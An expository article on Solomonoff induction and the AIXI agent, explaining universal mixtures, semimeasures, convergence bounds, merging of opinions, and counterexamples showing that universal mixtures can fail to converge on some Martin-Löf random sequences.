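# When universal-prior agents are guaranteed to learn: probability, Baire category and adversarial environments

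## Sequences, environments and the universal prior

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues. It starts with roughly one hypothesis for every way a computer program could generate the symbols. Each hypothesis has a positive starting weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as the symbols arrive. The starting weights form the universal prior. AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a prior of the same kind to choose actions. It weighs all the ways a program could describe its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either of them. They are of theoretical interest because they assume very little about the world and can be proved to learn under stated conditions.

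Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, proposed the method in the 1960s. Solomonoff (1964), *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, derived prior probabilities for sequences from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print them. He wrote in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, made the method rigorous. His definitions appear in a 1970 survey by Zvonkin and Levin, *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, and in the dissertation he finished in January 1971, published in English as Levin (2010), *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach*.

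### Strings, sequences and sources

The data are zeros and ones. A finite run of them, such as 0110, is a string, and an infinite run is a sequence. Larger finite alphabets work the same way.

A source is a probability measure on the infinite sequences, from which nature draws the data. To specify a source μ it is enough to give, for every string $x$, the probability $\mu(x)$ that the sequence begins with $x$. These numbers have to fit together. The empty string has probability 1, since every sequence begins with it, and the probability of a string divides without remainder between its two continuations:

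$$\mu(x0) + \mu(x1) = \mu(x).$$

For a fair coin, every string of length $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$. For a coin that lands on 1 with probability $\tfrac34$, the string 110 has probability $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac{9}{64}$. A source can also emit one fixed sequence, say 010101…, with certainty. Every prefix of that sequence then has probability 1, and all other strings have probability 0. Predicting a fixed pattern is therefore a special case of predicting a random process. The symbols also don't have to be independent of one another. For example, a source can repeat its previous symbol with probability $\tfrac{9}{10}$.

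Next-symbol probabilities come from a source by conditioning. After the string $x$, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is

$$\mu(1 \mid x) = \frac{\mu(x1)}{\mu(x)}.$$

For the biased coin this ratio is always 3/4. For the source of 010101… it is 0 if $x$ has even length and 1 if $x$ has odd length. A predictor is any rule that gives such a probability after every string, and multiplying its successive probabilities gives a measure. Measures and predictors are therefore nearly equivalent, except that after a string of probability zero the ratio is 0/0 and the measure yields no prediction.

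### A mixture of three hypotheses

A learner who does not know the source can put weights on several candidates and predict with their weighted average, the mixture ξ:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(x).$$

Suppose the candidates are the fair coin, the coin that favours 1 by three to one, and a source that emits only ones, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Before any data, the mixture's probability for a 1 is

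$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac14\cdot 1 = \tfrac{11}{16}.$$

If the first symbol is 1, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to a 1, which yields 4/16, 3/16 and 4/16. Dividing these by their total, 11/16, gives the new weights 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. The probability that the next symbol is also 1 rises to 3/4.

If the second symbol is 0, the all-ones source's weight drops to zero and stays there, because that source assigned that symbol probability zero. The fair coin's weight becomes proportional to $\tfrac{4}{11}\cdot\tfrac12$ and the biased coin's to $\tfrac{3}{11}\cdot\tfrac14$. After rescaling, these weights are 8/11 and 3/11.

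| | Before any data | After 1 | After 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the fair coin | 1/2 | 4/11 | 8/11 |
| Weight on the biased coin | 1/4 | 3/11 | 3/11 |
| Weight on all ones | 1/4 | 4/11 | 0 |
| Probability that the next symbol is 1 | 11/16 ≈ 0.69 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 25/44 ≈ 0.57 |

A mixture is itself a measure, and Bayesian updating is conditioning that measure, so computing $\xi(x)$ directly and conditioning gives the same predictions. For example, the mixture gives the string 10 probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{3}{16} = \tfrac{11}{64}$, which equals $\tfrac{11}{16}\cdot\tfrac14$, as it should.

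This recipe works for any countable list of hypotheses, not just three, provided the weights are positive and sum to at most 1.

### From computable measures to semimeasures

The obvious candidates for a universal list are the computable measures. A measure $\mu$ is computable if some program, given any string $x$ and number $n$, always halts and returns $\mu(x)$ to within $2^{-n}$. Since programs are finite strings, there are only countably many computable measures, so a mixture of all of them exists. This mixture was one of Solomonoff's proposals in 1964 (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

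No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. The reason is easiest to see with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list $f_0, f_1, f_2, \dots$, all the functions that a computer can evaluate on every input. Then $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also be computable on every input, so it would have to be on the list, yet it differs from each $f_n$ at the input $n$. A similar diagonal argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, rules out such a list for measures. A program can list all programs, but it cannot remove exactly those that run for ever on some input without answering.

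Levin solved this problem by keeping those programs. A monotone machine reads a stream of coin flips and prints symbols one after another, never erasing what it has printed. Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with $x$. If the machine keeps printing forever with probability 1, $\nu$ is a computable measure. But some machines can stop printing. For example, a machine might print a 1 and then read its first coin flip. On heads it computes forever without printing anything more, and on tails it copies the remaining flips to its output. Then $\nu(1) = 1$, but $\nu(10)$ and $\nu(11)$ are 1/4 each, so they sum to only 1/2.

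A function of this sort is a semimeasure: the empty string has probability at most 1, and the continuations of a string may have less probability between them than the string itself,

$$\nu(x0) + \nu(x1) \le \nu(x).$$

The shortfall is the probability that the output stops at $x$. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, explains that on some inputs the machine prints part of a string and then keeps calculating without printing anything more. Some authors have proposed more ambitious interpretations, such as the chance that the universe ends. Sterkenburg objects that if the framework can encode everything in a binary sequence, it could encode that ending too. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity. The history supports this view, since Zvonkin and Levin introduced the wider class partly because the computable measures have no universal element.

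The semimeasures that arise from monotone machines are exactly the lower semicomputable ones. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below with rising estimates that converge to its true value. For $\nu(x)$, the program tries more and more inputs for more and more steps and adds up the probability of those that have so far printed $x$, so the total can only grow. Computability would also require a bound on how much the total can still grow, which this program never has.

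A program can list all monotone machines, and with them all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$. The universal mixture is their weighted sum,

$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x), \qquad w_i > 0, \quad \sum_i w_i \le 1.$$

Solomonoff's own route leads to the same place. Feed fair coin flips to a universal monotone machine $U$, and take the probability that its output begins with $x$:

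$$M(x) = \sum_p 2^{-|p|},$$

where $p$ runs over the shortest inputs that suffice, meaning that $U$ prints a string beginning with $x$ on input $p$ but no longer does so if $p$ loses its last bit. An input of length $|p|$ contributes $2^{-|p|}$, so strings with short descriptions get more probability. This is the source of the claim that the universal prior embodies Occam's razor. Sterkenburg, who doubts the claim, points out that the two definitions pick out the same class of functions when the weights are computable: a choice of universal machine amounts to a choice of weights. There is accordingly no single $M$. There are infinitely many, and their predictions after a given string can differ a good deal.

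They share two properties. $M$ is itself lower semicomputable, so it is one of the semimeasures on its own list. It also dominates each semimeasure on the list, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that semimeasure gives it. $M$ is not a measure, because some of the machines in the mixture stall. Solomonoff fixed this by normalising, which rescales the two next-symbol probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1. In the stalling example above, each probability rises from a quarter to a half.

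### Adding actions

Unlike a predictor, an agent acts, and its actions may affect what it observes. At each time step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The actions and percepts up to some point form the history $h$. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept after any history and action, and a policy π gives the agent's next action after any history. Percepts may depend on the entire past but never on future actions. A source is an environment in which actions do not affect the percepts.

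In one example environment, an agent can press either of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 six times in ten. The right button gives no reward for its first ten presses and a reward of 1 for every press after that. An agent that presses only the left button never learns what the right one does. A sequence predictor does not have this problem, because it receives the same data whatever it predicts.

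To compare policies one needs a single number for a stream of rewards. Discounting supplies it. Each time step has a factor $\gamma_t \ge 0$, the factors have a finite sum, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of all the factors from $t$ onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν after history $h$ is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by what a reward of 1 at every step would bring:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big].$$

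Values therefore lie between 0 and 1 at every time step, so we can compare an agent's prospects at step ten with those at step ten million. With $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, pressing the left button for ever has value 0.6 and pressing the right one for ever has value $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. With $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$, which discounts future rewards less, pressing the right button has the higher value, about 0.90. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the highest that any policy attains. Such a policy exists when there are finitely many actions and percepts, as Leike and Hutter (2015) assume in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

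AIXI needs only one more step. Take all lower semicomputable environments (semimeasures again, since the stream of percepts may stop), give each a positive weight $w_\nu$, and form their mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

The double bar marks the actions as given. Environments assign probabilities only to percepts, so the agent's choices do not by themselves change the weights. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. After history $h$, it takes an action $a$ that maximises $V^*_\xi(ha)$, the value of taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. To find this value, one averages over the possible next percepts, takes the best action after each, and repeats this for all later steps. AIXI can take any action that ties for the maximum, so the weights alone may not determine a unique policy.

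### How far from computable

$M$ itself is only lower semicomputable, and its predictions are even harder to compute. The prediction $M(x1)/M(x)$ is a ratio of two numbers that a program can approximate from below, and as both approximations rise, their ratio may go up or down. The estimates still converge to the right answer, which makes the predictions limit computable, but the program gives no bound on the remaining error. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point to give its current answer. Sterkenburg is less reassured, because a forecaster has to stop somewhere, and if a computable rule decides when, the resulting predictor is computable and loses its universality. He also asks why, once computability is gone, one should not return to the plain mixture of computable measures, which is at least a proper measure.

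AIXI's computability depends on how value is defined in environments whose percepts may stop. Hutter's original definition counts only futures in which the percepts never end. With that definition and an infinite horizon, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, at least for some choices of universal machine. A recursive definition also counts the rewards that arrive before the percepts stop. Under it, they obtained a limit-computable agent whose value in ξ stays within any chosen ε of the optimum. The ε is there because of ties, where either action would do but it is not trivial to establish that the two are equally good.

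Incomputability limits who could use these learners, but whether they learn is a separate question. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes that the data come from an unknown source in a known countable class, which makes the problem realizable. Even then, a guarantee of learning may fail on some sequences that the source could emit, so we need to ask which data it covers. We also need to ask which sources it covers, because the lower semicomputable class is large but countable, while the possible sources are uncountable. When the data depend on the learner's actions, as with the two buttons, there is the further question of which environments it learns to act well in.

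## How the prior's weight on the truth produces almost-sure convergence

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the universal mixture learns to predict data from any computable source. The exact statement is that for every computable source μ, with μ-probability one,

$$M(a \mid x_{1:t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{1:t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

for each symbol $a$, where $x_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ symbols of the sequence that the source emits.

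A single predictor $M$ works for every computable μ, but the set of sequences on which it may fail depends on the source and has probability zero under that source. For example, on the sequence 1111…, $M$'s probability for another 1 tends to 1. This is right if the all-ones source produced the data and wrong if a fair coin did, but a fair coin produces this sequence with probability zero, so the theorem allows the failure. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) explains that one function can converge to so many sources because different sources typically produce different sequences, so the data indicate which probabilities to converge to.

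### From domination to convergence

The proof uses only one property of $M$, domination. If the source μ has weight $w > 0$ in the mixture, then for every string $x$

$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x).$$

The argument works for a mixture ξ over any countable class that contains μ, and $M$ is the case of interest.

The next ingredient is a measure of how far the mixture's next-symbol probabilities are from the source's. Relative entropy is convenient:

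$$d_t = \sum_a \mu(a \mid x_{<t}) \ln \frac{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a \mid x_{<t})},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. It also adds up neatly over time, because the logarithm turns the product of successive next-symbol probabilities into a sum. Taking expectations under μ gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[d_t] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\Big] \le \ln \frac1w.$$

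The inequality follows from domination, since μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most $1/w$. The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound also holds for the infinite sum.

Pinsker's inequality converts relative entropy into ordinary error. For a binary alphabet, the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1 is at most $\tfrac12 d_t$. This remains true if ξ is only a semimeasure. Raising ξ's probability for a 0 until the two probabilities sum to 1 can only lower $d_t$, and it leaves the difference at 1 unchanged. Therefore

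$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\xi(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac12 \ln \frac1w.$$

This is Solomonoff's bound. A nonnegative random quantity with a finite expectation is finite with probability one. So with μ-probability one the squared errors along the sequence have a finite sum, and therefore tend to zero. This completes the proof for two symbols. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends it to every finite alphabet.

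This argument does not require simpler sources to have larger weights, so Sterkenburg credits the mixture's reliability to domination alone. The weights do affect how tight the bound is. In a common version of the mixture, $w = 2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies μ, so the bound is tightest for simple sources.

### What the bound allows

Suppose the source has weight $2^{-20}$. Then $\ln(1/w) = 20 \ln 2 \approx 13.86$, and the expected sum of squared errors over the infinite future is at most 6.93. Every step with an error above 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 693. The actual number can be larger, but by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds 6,930 is at most one in ten.

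If the source emits one fixed sequence, no expectation is needed. The probabilities $M$ assigns to the true symbols multiply to at least $2^{-20}$, however long the data run. Since $1 - p \le -\ln p$, the probabilities it assigns to wrong symbols total at most 13.86, so they can exceed 0.1 at no more than 138 steps. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) state the general form of this bound for every computable sequence in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*.

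The number of wrong guesses is smaller still. Suppose one always guesses the symbol to which $M$ assigns the higher probability. If the guess is wrong, the true symbol had probability at most 1/2, so the product of probabilities falls by at least half. Since the product starts at 1 and never drops below $2^{-20}$, there can be at most 20 wrong guesses.

Even someone who knows μ will sometimes guess a random source's next symbol wrong, so we count how many more mistakes the mixture makes. Leike proved that if the source's next-symbol probabilities always stay at least ε away from 1/2, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most $\ln(1/w)/\varepsilon$. The gap helps because the mixture's guess differs from that of someone who knows μ only when the mixture's probability is on the wrong side of 1/2, which requires an error of at least ε. For the coin that lands on 1 three times in four,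 with weight $2^{-20}$, the bound is about 55 extra mistakes over the whole sequence. Without such a gap, the available bound grows with the square root of the expected number of mistakes made by someone who knows μ.

### The ratio of mixture to source

One can also prove convergence by following the ratio

$$Z_t = \frac{\xi(x_{1:t})}{\mu(x_{1:t})}$$

along the sequence. Take the earlier mixture of a fair coin, a biased coin and the all-ones source, and suppose that the fair coin is the true source. Before any data the ratio is 1. If the first symbol is 1, it becomes $\tfrac{11}{16} / \tfrac12 = \tfrac{11}{8}$, and if the first symbol is 0, it becomes $\tfrac{5}{16} / \tfrac12 = \tfrac58$. A fair coin makes these two outcomes equally likely, so the expected value is still 1. The same calculation works after any string, except that for a semimeasure the expected value may fall.

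A process whose expected next value is never above its present value is a supermartingale. A gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game is a standard example. Joseph Doob proved that a nonnegative supermartingale converges to a finite limit with probability one. That limit could be zero, as it is for a gambler who goes broke, but domination rules this out because $Z_t \ge w$ at all times. In the example the ratio can never fall below 1/2, the weight of the fair coin. Now, if a quantity converges to a positive limit, the factor by which it changes at each step tends to 1. Here that factor is

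$$\frac{Z_t}{Z_{t-1}} = \frac{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

So the mixture's probability for the symbol that actually occurs, divided by the source's, converges to 1.

The supermartingale argument is shorter than the entropy proof but does not limit the number of large errors. Solomonoff's bound does, because it shows that the expected squared errors have a finite sum. This property, called convergence in mean sum, implies convergence with probability one. The supermartingale argument, however, controls the ratio of the two probabilities, which is more demanding than controlling their difference when both are small. Hutter later obtained both advantages by proving, without martingales, that the square root of the ratio on observed symbols converges to 1 in mean sum.

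The restriction to observed symbols is necessary, as an example from Hutter shows. At step $t$, one source emits a 1 with probability $\tfrac12 t^{-3}$ and another does so with probability $\tfrac12 t^{-2}$. Suppose the first is the true source and each has prior weight 1/2. The true source emits only 0s with probability about 0.45. The other source would do the same with probability about 0.36, so even infinitely many 0s do not eliminate it, and its weight settles at about 0.44. The mixture's probability for a 1 then shrinks like $t^{-2}$, while the true probability shrinks like $t^{-3}$. By step 1,000 the mixture overestimates the probability of a 1 by a factor of more than 400. The difference between the two probabilities is only about two parts in ten million at that step and still converges to zero, but the factor of 400 would matter to someone taking bets on a 1 at long odds.

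Predictions can converge even if the learner never identifies the source. In the example, the weight on the true source settles at about 0.56.

### Probabilities for the infinite future

A source determines more than next-symbol probabilities. It also gives a probability to events such as "there will never be another 0" or "the long-run frequency of 1s is 3/4", which depend on the whole infinite sequence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a predictor can learn these probabilities as well. Their condition is absolute continuity: any event that has probability zero under the predictor must also have probability zero under the source. Their conclusion is strong merging, which means that with μ-probability one

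$$\sup_A \big|\,\xi(A \mid x_{1:t}) - \mu(A \mid x_{1:t})\,\big| \to 0,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. After enough data, the predictor is nearly right about everything at once.

Domination implies absolute continuity, because $\xi(A) \ge w\,\mu(A)$ holds for every event $A$, not just for strings, so $M$ merges strongly with every computable source. In Leike's example, if the source never produces a non-black raven, the mixture's probability that all ravens, past and future, are black tends to 1, although the data at any time contain only finitely many ravens.

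Absolute continuity is weaker than domination. In another of Leike's examples, the source emits 1s with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, and from then on behaves like a fair coin. The predictor treats the data as fair coin flips from the start. It does not dominate the source, because the ratio of its probability to the source's on an initial run of $t$ ones is $(3/4)^t$, which has no positive lower bound. But a 0 appears with probability one, and after it their predictions agree exactly, so the source is still absolutely continuous with respect to the predictor.

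Strong merging requires absolute continuity, at least for predictors that give every finite string positive probability. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published this converse in 1994, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) also proves a version of it. Suppose some event $A$ has probability zero under the predictor but probability $\alpha > 0$ under the source. No finite string of data can raise the predictor's probability for $A$ above zero. The source's conditional probability for $A$ varies with the data, but its average under the source over all strings of length $t$ equals $\alpha$ for every $t$. It therefore cannot tend to zero with probability one, so the predictor and the source do not strongly merge.

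It is often enough to predict the next symbol or the next few. Weak merging requires only that next-symbol probabilities converge, and Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky showed that this is equivalent to convergence over any fixed number of steps ahead. Strong merging requires that the ratio $Z_t$ not tend to zero, but Kalai and Lehrer showed that weak merging holds if the step-by-step factor $Z_t/Z_{t-1}$ tends to 1 with probability one, even if $Z_t$ itself tends to zero.

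Laplace's rule for biased coins is a case where it does dwindle. After $t$ tosses of which $k$ came up 1, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{t+2}.$$

This converges to the coin's bias θ with probability one by the law of large numbers, whatever θ is, so Laplace's rule merges weakly with coins of every bias. It does not merge strongly with coins whose bias is strictly between 0 and 1. The rule is equivalent to a uniform prior over all biases, which gives each exact value probability zero. After any amount of data, the event that the long-run frequency of 1s is exactly θ therefore still has probability zero under Laplace's rule, but probability one under the source.

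For a fair coin that has come up 1 in exactly half of its tosses, the ratio $Z_t$ is about 0.12 after 100 tosses and about 0.013 after 10,000. The rule also does not converge in mean sum, because its expected squared error at step $t$ is roughly $1/(4t)$ for a fair coin, and the sum of these terms is infinite.

No predictor can give positive probability to the exact long-run frequency of every possible coin. The events "the frequency is exactly θ" are mutually exclusive and there are uncountably many of them, but a probability measure can give positive probability to only countably many mutually exclusive events. The universal mixture succeeds for the computable biases because it gives each of them positive weight. For example, it gives positive probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 3/4.

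Researchers disagree about which kind of merging matters. Leike considers merging, rather than accurate guessing of symbols, the essential property for an agent, because an agent needs correct beliefs about the consequences of its actions. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, uses one-step-ahead forecasts because his framework makes no probabilistic assumptions about events outside the forecasting game, which makes infinite-horizon forecasts much less natural. He also criticises results stated in terms of absolute continuity as "bulk" results, which concern whole measures and not single sequences. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, considers a still more lenient criterion, due to Lehrer and Smorodinsky, which allows large errors to continue forever if the fraction of steps with such errors tends to zero.

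### What the theorem leaves out

Solomonoff's bound limits the number of large errors but not when the last one occurs. Consider a source that emits a billion 1s and then only 0s. A short program can produce this sequence, so the source's weight is not especially small. $M$ soon becomes confident that the next bit will be 1, and it makes a large error at step 1,000,000,001 because the earlier data contain no sign of the change.

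Even when the 1s go on for ever, the error shrinks unevenly. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that the probability $M$ gives to a 0 after $n$ ones is $2^{-K(n)}$ up to constant factors, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $n$. This probability is below $1/n$ for most $n$, but it is far higher when $n$ has a short description, as large powers of ten do. The sum over all $n$ is finite, so these spikes are rare, but they never stop. For any computable function that tends to zero, the error exceeds that function at infinitely many steps.

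Ming Li and Paul Vitányi once overlooked this irregularity and claimed, in the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, that the expected squared error at step $t$ falls faster than $1/t$. Hutter pointed out that a finite sum of these errors does not imply that rate. For example, terms equal to $1/\sqrt{t}$ when $t$ is a cube and zero otherwise have a finite sum, yet at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ the term is 0.001, a thousand times larger than $1/t$.

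No single bound holds for all computable sources, either. The weights sum to at most 1, so only finitely many sources can have a weight above any given positive threshold, and $\ln(1/w)$ is therefore unbounded across sources. The predictions can in fact be bad for arbitrarily long. For any $n$, there is a string of length $n$ in which $M$ gives each symbol probability at most 1/2. Following this string with 0s forever gives a computable sequence, so $M$ eventually learns it, but for the first $n$ steps $M$ does no better than a coin flip. By domination, the weight of this sequence is at most $2^{-n}$.

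The weight $w$ also depends on the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, replacing one machine with another changes $K(\mu)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $\mu$, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. The convergence theorem therefore holds for every universal machine, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. If it is 1,000 bits, the weight of our example source may drop from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-1020}$. The bound on the expected sum of squared errors then rises from 6.93 to about 354, and the bound on the expected number of errors above 0.1 from 693 to about 35,000.

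Sterkenburg adds that for any particular string, one can pick two universal machines that assign it probabilities differing by as large a factor as one likes. For any two universal mixtures, there are also infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other. When the data come from a computable source, the predictions do converge to each other with probability one, since both converge to the truth. For agents, a bad choice of machine can do more lasting damage, because their choices affect what they see.

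The theorem does not cover sources outside the class, because they have $w = 0$ and the bound is then infinite. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply when absolute continuity fails. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) is an attempt to overcome this limitation. It describes absolute continuity as natural if the theorem concerns only a Bayesian's own beliefs, but restrictive when comparing two forecasters. Sterkenburg similarly argues that assuming a computable process generates the data is an inductive assumption that is hard to evaluate.

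$M$ can still learn to predict well on average when the true source is outside the class. Take a coin whose bias is an incomputable number $r$. $M$ gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of 1s is exactly $r$, so by the converse of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem it cannot merge strongly with this source. But $M$ dominates every coin with a rational bias, and there are rational biases arbitrarily close to $r$. Leike shows that this is enough for $M$'s average error to tend to zero.

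## Convergence on individual random sequences

Solomonoff's theorem does not identify the sequences on which $M$ may fail. If the source is a fair coin, every individual sequence has probability zero, so the theorem alone cannot rule out failure on any particular one. Failure on a sequence that looks like the output of a fair coin would be harder to accept than failure on 1111…, which looks nothing like it. Determining whether such failures exist requires a definition of randomness for single sequences.

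### What makes a single sequence random

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf proposed the standard definition of a random sequence in 1966. An effective test for a computable source μ is a program that takes a number $k$ and lists strings, possibly without end. The probability that the source's output begins with one of these strings must be at most $2^{-k}$. A sequence fails the test if, for every $k$, it begins with a string on the list for $k$. For example, a program that lists only the string of $k$ ones is a test for the fair coin, and only 1111… fails it. Sequences in which the frequency of 1s does not approach 1/2 fail other tests.

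A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every effective test. Each test is given by a program, so there are only countably many, and each excludes a null set (a set of probability zero). A sequence drawn from μ is therefore Martin-Löf random with probability one. For a fair coin, these sequences nevertheless form a meagre set, which is topologically negligible.

Levin found an equivalent definition that uses $M$ itself. A sequence ω is Martin-Löf random for μ exactly when there is a constant $c$ such that, for all $n$,

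$$M(\omega_{1:n}) \le c\,\mu(\omega_{1:n}).$$

One can think of the ratio $M/\mu$ as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the source. This wealth stays bounded on a random sequence.

To see why the definitions agree, suppose first that ω fails a test. Let $\mu(U_k \cap x)$ be the probability that the source's output begins with $x$ and also begins with some string on the list for $k$. Then

$$\nu(x) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{2^k}{k(k+1)}\, \mu(U_k \cap x)$$

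is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, because the terms for the empty string sum to at most 1. Once a prefix of ω includes a string on the list for $k$, ν gives that prefix at least $2^k/(k(k+1))$ times its probability under μ. Since $M$ dominates ν, the ratio $M/\mu$ is unbounded along ω. Conversely, the probability that $M/\mu$ ever exceeds $2^k$ is at most $2^{-k}$, and a program can list the strings at which it does. Sequences with an unbounded ratio therefore fail a test.

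### Why a bounded ratio is not enough

On any sequence that is random by Levin's definition, domination keeps the ratio $M/\mu$ above $w$, and randomness keeps it below $c$. These bounds alone don't prove that $M$ converges, because a bounded ratio can oscillate for ever. If the ratio also had a limit, convergence on the observed symbols would follow as in the supermartingale argument, but Doob's theorem only gives a limit with probability one. Li and Vitányi used this argument in their textbook to conclude that $M$ converges on every random sequence. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether their result was true.

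Solomonoff's error bound did not settle the matter either. Turning it into an effective test that excludes all sequences with an infinite sum of errors would require a program to approximate the errors from below, but Hutter points out that no program can approximate $M$'s next-symbol probabilities in this way.

He also studied a simpler version of the problem, which replaces $M$ in Levin's definition with a mixture ξ over a countable class of coins. A sequence then counts as random for a coin μ in the class if $\xi/\mu$ stays bounded. This requirement is weaker than Martin-Löf randomness because ξ detects fewer regularities than $M$.

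Suppose the class contains just two coins, which land on 1 with probability 1/4 and 3/4, and each has weight 1/2. On the sequence 010101…, both coins give the first $2n$ symbols probability $(3/16)^n$, and so does ξ. The sequence therefore counts as random for both coins. The mixture's probability for a 1 alternates between 1/2 and 3/8, so it doesn't converge to either coin's probability. If the class also contained a coin with a bias near 1/2, that coin would eventually outweigh the other two.

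Hutter proved that this generalises. ξ converges on all sequences that are random in this weaker sense if the biases are dense, meaning that every interval between 0 and 1 contains one of them, but it fails on some if there is a gap between two neighbouring biases. Since ξ is a mixture and dominates the true coin in both cases, these two properties alone do not determine whether $M$ converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

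### A random sequence on which prediction fails

Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, constructed a universal mixture that fails on a Martin-Löf random sequence. Their source is a fair coin. They start with any $M$ and choose a sequence α one symbol at a time:

$$\alpha_n = 0 \ \text{ if } M(\alpha_{<n}0) \le 2^{-n}, \qquad \alpha_n = 1 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

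This keeps $M(\alpha_{1:n})$ at or below $2^{-n}$. If $M$ assigns more than $2^{-n}$ to the string ending in 0, it assigns less to the string ending in 1, because the two values sum to at most $2^{-(n-1)}$. Since $2^{-n}$ is the fair coin's probability, α is Martin-Löf random with $c = 1$.

No program can compute α, but one can approximate it. As the program's estimates of $M$ rise, its approximation to α moves later in dictionary order, which we will call moving right. Let $\nu(x)$ be the probability that a fair coin produces a sequence that begins with $x$ and lies to the left of α. This semimeasure is lower semicomputable because the approximations to α only move right.

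If α has a 0 at step $n$ and a 1 at step $n+1$, then any sequence that begins with $\alpha_{<n}1$ lies to the right of α, so ν predicts 0 at step $n$ with probability 1. Any sequence that begins with $\alpha_{1:n}0$ lies to the left of α, so $\nu(\alpha_{1:n})$ is at least $2^{-n-1}$. The probability ν gives the data is therefore at least half of $M$'s.

It remains to give ν a large enough weight. The mixture

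$$M' = \tfrac89\,\nu + \tfrac19\,M$$

is universal because it contains a fixed fraction of $M$. At each of these steps it gives a 0 probability at least 2/3, although the fair coin gives it 1/2. The pair 01 appears at a quarter of all positions in α, as it must in a random sequence, so these errors never die out. Normalising $M'$ does not help, since this can only raise its probability for a 0.

A second proof by Hutter and Muchnik adds only an arbitrarily small amount of another semimeasure to $M$. They build this semimeasure so that its ratio to the fair coin keeps switching between 1 and 1/2 along α. If $M$'s ratio converges, the new mixture's ratio therefore oscillates. Hence either $M$ or the new mixture fails to converge on α, though the proof does not determine which.

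### Every universal mixture fails somewhere

These proofs left open whether a better choice of universal mixture would avoid the problem. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that for every universal mixture with lower semicomputable weights, there is a Martin-Löf random sequence for the fair coin on which the mixture's predictions do not converge to 1/2. This sequence is constructed in the same way as α, but from the given mixture.

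They first proved the weaker result that $M$'s probabilities for 0 and 1 cannot both converge to 1/2 along α. One component of the mixture $M$ is a semimeasure that agrees with $M$ on every prefix of α but gives no probability to a 1 wherever α has a 0. Because it agrees with $M$ along α, its weight never changes as the data arrive. At each 0 in α, its two next-symbol probabilities sum to less than 1, so $M$'s do too. $M$'s sum falls short by at least a fixed amount, which would be impossible if both probabilities converged to 1/2.

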